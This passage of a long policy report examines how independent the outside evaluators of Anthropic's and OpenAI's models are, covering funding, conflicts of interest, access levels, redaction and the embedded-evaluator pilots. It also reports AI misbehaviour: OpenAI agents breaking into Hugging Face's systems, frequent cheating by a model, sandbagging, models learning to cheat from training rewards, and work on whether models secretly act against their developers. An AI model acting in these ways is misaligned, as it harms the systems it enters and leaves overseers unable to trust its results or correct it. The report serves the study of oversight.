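Anthropic pays Accenture directly. When it announced the arrangement, it cited the urgency of the work and acknowledged that no settled funding system existed. It added that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources." Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out the tension between that view and the direct payment. Anthropic's candour is welcome, but it does not remove the incentive the fee gives Accenture to please its client.

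METR relies mainly on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among its funders, along with groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI.

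METR does accept model access and large numbers of free tokens from developers, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A developer could withdraw these without breaking a contract. If that happened, METR's new funding should make it easier to pay for computing, but METR couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

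For-profit evaluators also have investors to satisfy. Vals AI, which builds tests of professional work, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that money isn't Goodfire's only aim, but an evaluator still has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor.

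Goodfire also has a link to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in the company in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). If Anthropic still owns that stake, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

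A **pooled fund** would collect money from several developers and choose and pay the evaluators. In the version that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025, each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19–100 billion, that is roughly $10–50 million each, similar to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Five such companies would provide $50–250 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate evaluators and give them a protected way to report interference.

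The fund would break the direct link between a developer's payment and an evaluator's next contract. Developers might still influence the fund, because under the proposal their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring the founders together and provide the first money. A company could also threaten to stop contributing after a bad report, unless the law required it to contribute.

| Who pays | Example | Who chooses the evaluator | Remaining pressure on the evaluator |
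|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture's Faculty | The developer | Keeping the client |
| Donors | METR | The developer, by granting access | Keeping access and free computing; pleasing donors |
| Investors and customers | Vals AI | The customer, for commissioned work | Winning more business |
| Taxpayers | UK AISI, CAISI | The developer, by agreeing to take part | Keeping access; political priorities |
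| Several developers | The proposed fund | The fund | Keeping the fund's members from leaving |

### Other business, friends and job offers

Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025 to encourage companies to use Anthropic's products. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement breaks the first condition in the evaluators' letter if that business is significant. NPR found that the two companies' press releases on the evaluation didn't address the possible conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

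Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients and could probably survive without Anthropic. But a firm can want a client's business to grow without depending on that client, so the test of financial dependence is too weak to rule out this conflict of interest.

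METR's ties to AI companies are mostly personal. It has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke its access.

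A more elaborate accusation concerns METR's donors. In September, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately depends on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that the money reached it through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz's foundation owns shares in Anthropic. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes put the donated shares at no more than 0.8% of the company, worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. The article also quotes a commenter who noted that Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

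Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Even if the money followed the route Bass described, that wouldn't show that a donor had tried to influence METR's findings or that METR had let one do so. But METR's funding rule does have a gap, because it excludes money from AI companies and their employees but not from foundations that own shares in those companies. METR could close the gap by publishing its major donors' holdings, as far as it knows them.

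METR says in its defence that it chooses its own research methods, takes no payment from the companies and discloses its ties. It has also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias" when assigning staff. These measures address the charge of secrecy, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on whether a particular friendship matters.

METR's findings provide limited evidence of its independence. On 5 November, it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress. So we can't tell from this finding whether METR would publish something that clearly hurt Anthropic.

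One evaluator on that report had been discussing a job with Anthropic. The report's disclosures follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. METR could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman, who found the disclosure of the job talks in the report, argues that the question should also cover recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The journal PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Of these ties, a pending job offer is the easiest to deal with, because the evaluator can leave the project or postpone the talks.

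Evaluators also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that METR board member Rajiv Dattani used to be a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI has hired both organisations. This isn't improper, but agreement among several evaluators is less reassuring than it appears if they share advisers, donors and offices.

### Who sets the questions and controls the conclusions?

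An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to the developer can still be answering a question the developer chose, especially if its task is what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation rather than a robustness assessment using the evaluator's own methods. In the invented hacking test, an evaluator doing confirmation might establish that the team had correctly counted nine valid successes, but wouldn't necessarily find that ten attempts per exercise would have been more realistic than one.

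OpenAI's agreements fall between confirmation and a robustness assessment. They mostly concern how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, not what the models can do, but they show how a developer and an evaluator can divide control over the questions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI selected the run, and METR sets the priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey, though the largest run is a sensible place to look. Apollo Research will assess four specific claims, including that training didn't reward a model for secretly working against its developers. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, thezvi observes, although Amodei had named that as a main task for embedded evaluators.

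An evaluator's control over its conclusions depends partly on how well the developer knows it. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). It reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports until they understand its models and have built a working relationship with it. A company might reasonably fear that a new evaluator will misunderstand its systems or leak a secret, but this policy means that new evaluators have to please Anthropic before they gain independence, and some may keep trying to please it afterwards. Anthropic could reduce the problem by checking reports only for confidential information and factual errors.

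An evaluator can be free to reach its own conclusions but unable to publish all the evidence for them. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports. In METR's evaluation of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder saying, after the November report, that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also said that Anthropic had redacted a lot.

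### When the client pays the auditor

Financial auditors face a similar conflict because the companies they audit pay them. In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its books. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

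Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It let companies go on paying their auditors but restricted the relationship in several ways:

- An audit firm can't sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial software, to a listed company that it audits.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor and sets its pay.
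- A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can punish them. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for its work.

A similar ban on AI evaluators providing other services would probably make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling Anthropic's products. The hiring rule would also be simple to copy, since a committee of outside directors could choose a developer's evaluators.

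Rotation reduces how much an auditor can lose by giving a harsh report. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks such a report would raise its risk of losing the contract from 25% to 75%. The report's expected cost to the evaluator is $10 million if ten years of work remain, but $1 million if only one year does. The American rule requires a change of partner but not of firm, so the firm still has the larger sum at stake. Tech Policy Press proposes rotating the evaluators, as listed companies in the United Kingdom must eventually do with their auditors, but each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

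Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Such a body could inspect logs and re-score a sample of tests, much as the engineering colleges re-checked pollution readings in Gujarat.

Oversight bodies also have weaknesses. In 2019, KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Like the guards at Y-12, KPMG staff knew about the test in advance. They had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through people KPMG had hired from the PCAOB, and had revised some of their work before the inspectors arrived. A cooling-off period before inspectors could join audit firms might have helped.

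Accounting also has detailed, widely accepted standards, so an inspector can tell whether an auditor followed them. AI evaluators still disagree about harnesses, budgets and scoring rules. An overseer could punish an evaluator for hiding a payment or a failed run, but proving that an evaluator had chosen a weak harness to please a client would be much harder.

### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

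The main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude the best evaluators. Freedman told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Many people learned to test advanced models by working for the companies that build them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess.

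This is a good argument against banning everyone who has ever worked for a developer. It is a much weaker defence of current business ties, pending job offers or letting the developer choose its evaluator, since none of these makes an evaluator more skilled.

Fortune (2026) argues instead that evaluators, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have the expertise, but that no system requires and rewards independent work. That may be too optimistic about the next year or two, because knowing how to audit accounts doesn't prepare someone to elicit a model's hacking ability. Relying on large audit and consulting firms could also bring back the problem of evaluators having other business with the companies they evaluate. But demand seems to attract money, as it has for METR and Vals AI, and some of that money can pay for training. NAAIMES (2026), the government testing network's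 guidance on automated evaluations, is partly meant to help new evaluators get started.

Rules can also limit what a person with a conflict may do instead of excluding them. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An AI evaluator could let a former Anthropic engineer work on the prompts and harness for a test of Claude, while colleagues without such ties apply the scoring rule and write the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations lacking some of the necessary skills form consortia or use subcontractors, which would make this division of work easier for small evaluators.

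The former engineer could still stop the elicitation too early, so the team would need to set a minimum amount of effort in advance, as in the sample plan, or have a second person without ties to the developer repeat part of the work. Both safeguards take time, but they require far fewer experts without ties than a rule that excludes everyone with a past connection to the developer.

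## What may outside evaluators see and publish?

An evaluator with no ties to a developer still depends on the developer for access. Suppose an outside team repeats the invented hacking test on the version of the model that customers use. The model solves 3 of the 40 exercises and refuses most of the others. The team can accurately report a score of 7.5%, but it can't tell whether the model could have solved the exercises it refused. If the contract also forbids the team to say which version it tested, readers will probably take 7.5% as a measure of the model's ability.

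### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three Access Levels (ALs) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. These cover only what an evaluator is given: the model, information about it, and time. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, by contrast, rate how much confidence an audit can provide.

With **black-box access**, an evaluator can only prompt the model and read its answers. **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the model's inner workings and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). With **white-box access**, the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations.

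| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions that don't refuse, earlier versions from training, and the model's written reasoning | An outline of the training data, details of the safeguards, and the developer's statements about its own test results | At least 20 working days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
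| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and the probabilities the model gives to each token | AL1, plus how the developer ran its own tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 working days | A more reliable upper estimate of ability, and how well the safeguards resist targeted attacks |
| AL3 | White-box | AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | The most accurate estimate of ability, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

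The token probabilities available at AL2 make rare answers easier to find. If a dangerous answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a 60% chance, the chance of that exact answer is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. An evaluator at AL1 would have to ask the question about 27,000 times to see the answer once on average, while an evaluator at AL2 could calculate its probability directly. The total chance of a dangerous answer is higher, because other wordings could be just as dangerous, so neither method is enough alone.

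Fine-tuning can expose sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. If a model fails the hacking exercises but solves them after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the skill already. At AL3, evaluators can also look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity.

Even AL1 requires more than many evaluators have received. It calls for 20 days, a figure Charnock and colleagues take from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is too short to build new tests or rerun many failed ones, and extra documents don't help evaluators who have no time to read them. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that developers could clearly provide AL2. They wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model,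 whose files the developer keeps private. They relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had better access than the paper describes.

The three levels also barely cover access to the company itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arise earlier in development, and that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings. To judge that, an evaluator has to read internal records and talk to staff.

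### When OpenAI approved the report

In July 2025, OpenAI described its publication rules in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Anyone who tested a model after its release could publish freely. Results from earlier tests fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's findings appeared in its system cards.

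METR evaluated GPT-5 under such an agreement the following month. In a note on independence, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR included nearly the same note in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, explaining that approval was required because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

For that evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. It also answered a questionnaire and provided a guide to setting up the harness. This is close to the model access in AL1 and does not include the fine-tuning or token probabilities of AL2.

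OpenAI's right of approval didn't keep awkward findings out of the GPT-5.6 Sol report, which described frequent cheating and gave three incompatible time horizons. But readers can't tell whether an earlier draft was harsher. It is also hard to see why communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's reputation, had to approve the report when lawyers and security specialists could have checked it for secrets.

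When an evaluator can't see the evidence, it can ask the developer for an **attestation**, a formal statement that something is true. Charnock and colleagues mention one in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. The evaluator still can't check the claim, but a developer risks more by making a false statement on the record than by staying silent.

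In February and March 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a notice that, except where marked, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The notice tells readers more than the redactions alone would, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

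### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters reports that the investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers told OpenAI about gaps in the data, but didn't receive a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit.

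An investigator can notice a missing file only if something else indicates that it exists. The researchers found these gaps because they had enough other material to compare, and they could use the new transcripts because OpenAI let them return. With only the original two days, they would probably have had to draw their conclusions from an incomplete record. The researchers' persistence and OpenAI's flexibility deserve credit, but the original terms didn't guarantee either.

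Three researchers each spent six days on site, or 18 person-days in total. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. With more time, the researchers could have checked more of it themselves.

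OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, published in August. METR and Redwood said they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

They also made the less common disclosure that they had worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after future serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A developer can therefore affect a report without redacting anything, and a count of redactions wouldn't reveal that effect. The worry was not unreasonable, because OpenAI had no duty to let them in. But if evaluators soften a report to protect future access, readers learn less from the access the evaluators already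 have. An independent reader could compare the draft written before the developer commented with the published version and say whether the changes altered the report's meaning.

### What the companies asked for in October

When Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, however, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as the 5th, both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

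Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Neither reply contradicts much of what the sources said. Anthropic's objection is consistent with it having sought control in some discussions, and it acknowledged wanting to approve reports by new evaluators. A company can also control much of what is published through redaction, depending on what it counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Still, the sources were anonymous, and a demand made during a negotiation may not end up in the final contract.

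On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

### The embedded arrangements

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four arrangements, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as pilots. The table compares all five.

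| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Access | Who sets the questions | Redaction and right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Much like that of Anthropic's risk staff, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR controls its methods and criteria | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings. METR can dispute redactions publicly. |
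| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data and records; approved staff | Four claims agreed with OpenAI | Two public reports. OpenAI can seek redactions, including of evidence, but not only because a finding is unfavourable. |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a study of monitoring may follow | A first phase, with no fixed length in the published summary | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records | OpenAI chose the run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI's stated general practice is to redact confidential information without approving the full text. |
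| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Agreed with OpenAI; Transluce can add some of its own tests | Transluce controls the text. OpenAI can seek redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private. |
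| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging models during training | Continuing collaboration | Internal models and systems | Set mainly by the needs of OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses. |

Anthropic's terms give METR much more freedom than OpenAI's communications and legal staff gave it in June. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic and METR set the categories of permitted redactions in advance. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. It withholds details of the model's architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when they are important to an assessment.

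Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can remove its outside evaluators.

METR's terms also apply only to METR, the one evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, and it is currently reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. It therefore has the weakest publication rights while checking one of the most serious dangers. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

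Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo will need that right because the rules on talking to staff are strict. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI attests to it.

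Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only agreed models, periods and questions. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could check the logs only if the agreed period included that weekend. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publicly report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would learn that information was missing, but they might not learn that the monitoring had been switched off.

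The rule has a legitimate purpose, since office gossip can be wrong and evaluators should check it. A fairer rule would let evaluators publish an employee's account as unconfirmed, after removing anything that identifies the employee or reveals a secret.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

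The most restrictive term covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce will test at least one of these and give the committee an unredacted report, but it can't publish the results. An internal model can cause harm before release, as Apollo argues in its case for embedded evaluators. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed dangerous behaviour in the internal one, the public would see only the finding about released models. The committee could act on the finding about the internal model, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

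Of the four evaluators, Goodfire may come closest to white-box access, because it studies the internal workings of OpenAI's models, although its job least resembles an audit.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Altman pledged in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In its November announcement, OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called this "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims.

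Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She values such conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an unlisted employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would have good reason not to try.

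OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

The best evidence on this question comes from Transluce, which has strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI but writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. By November, then, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, at least for Transluce, though it could still do so later. Apollo's approved list and agreed periods are also hard to reconcile with that promise. thezvi considers the pilots worthwhile but notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

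Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat. According to thezvi, they had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. The three argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

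The stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Critics say OpenAI was restricting what its staff could tell the people it had invited to check its work. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but warns that they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

Both explanations could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, whether the evaluators needed it, and whether OpenAI had made the rule clear. The three researchers have a personal stake in how people see OpenAI's treatment of evaluators. But their criticism of the November terms doesn't depend on who was right about the dismissals, because the evaluators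 themselves published the most important restrictions.

### Protecting secrets without hiding risks

The companies have legitimate secrets to protect. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Token probabilities alone can reveal something about a model's size and design. An evaluator who later joins a rival may bring useful knowledge without copying any files.

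Outside evaluators are also a target for attackers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of risk from giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work ends. Google supported the project, but its workshops included evaluators as well as developers. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

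Tests can also go wrong. After incidents in outside hacking evaluations of its models, OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review is sensible, but keeping evaluation in-house wouldn't solve the problem, because the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test.

Many precautions place little burden on the evaluator. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises and computers, and use the model through an interface without access to its files. Their accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record which documents they opened. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use such measures.

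Other precautions would do more damage. Reuters reports that the October talks covered having company employees watch embedded teams at work. Their presence might protect secrets, but few employees would criticise their employer in front of a colleague sent to observe. Computer logs could protect documents while interviews stayed private, as METR proposed.

The talks also covered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals, and Anthropic already has a version of it, under which METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. But barring whole organisations would tie up a large share of the qualified evaluators. Five developers that each wanted two would need ten of the few dozen organisations in the world with the right skills. It would also prevent comparisons like METR's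 study of four developers in early 2026, which required one organisation to see inside all of them.

The hardest conflict arises when the evidence for a finding is confidential. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to cheat because of how the developer rewarded it during training. The reward may be a valuable trade secret, but unless the report describes it, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. The promise not to redact a passage merely because it is unfavourable doesn't help much here, since the passage is also confidential.

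Sometimes the evaluator can describe the type of reward without the details, or give a range instead of an exact figure. If that isn't enough, someone outside both organisations, such as a government institute, could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether the hidden passages support the conclusion. The OpenAI board committee that receives Transluce's unredacted report could do the same, though its statement would carry less weight because the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

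Delaying publication can hide a finding as effectively as redacting it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit the next day. But if the agreement sets no deadline, the developer could release the model, sell it for months and replace it before anyone outside learned what the evaluator had found. A fixed period would prevent this, with an extension only if the evaluator agreed that the flaw was still dangerous.

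## What has outside review changed in developers' own assessments?

Besides testing models, METR reviews the Risk Reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough to use. In each review, METR checks whether the evidence supports Anthropic's argument. METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

The process began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer set out to mislead it.

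METR later reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research and development in both the February and August 2026 reports, so readers can follow what happened to METR's objections.

### Sixteen employees and one question

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research. A model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up dangerous science, or help build stronger AI faster than anyone could check it.

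METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes why Anthropic considered the risk low in every field. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, the field it understands best, and for that reason the one it treated as an early sign of what models could do in other fields.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so they could no longer show what the model couldn't do. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

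Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Asking staff is reasonable when tests no longer help, and a follow-up can clear up a misunderstanding. But Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-ups could correct only errors that overstated the risk. If someone had answered "unlikely" because they imagined too high a threshold, nobody would have discovered the mistake.

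### METR's objections

METR began its review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the five follow-ups, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether research was speeding up. Anthropic also sent benchmark results and examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 had made. METR also reused material from its earlier review of the model's potential for sabotage, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

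METR thought the survey's wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher safety level under the company's policy. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

The survey's answer scale was a bigger problem. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a researcher, they would all have answered "unlikely". A 40% chance is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

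METR had nine objections. It rated objections "significant" if they created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "minor" if they were very unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion.

| Objection | Rating | Still in the updated review? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Yes |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Yes |
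| AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | No |
| The follow-ups may have pushed staff towards low-risk answers | Minor | Yes |
| The survey's wording was leading | Minor | Yes |
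| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Yes |
| The report omitted the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the harness | Minor | No |

The third objection would apply even to a perfect survey. AI systems could write all the code and run and analyse every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Researchers would still have jobs, but AI could progress much faster.

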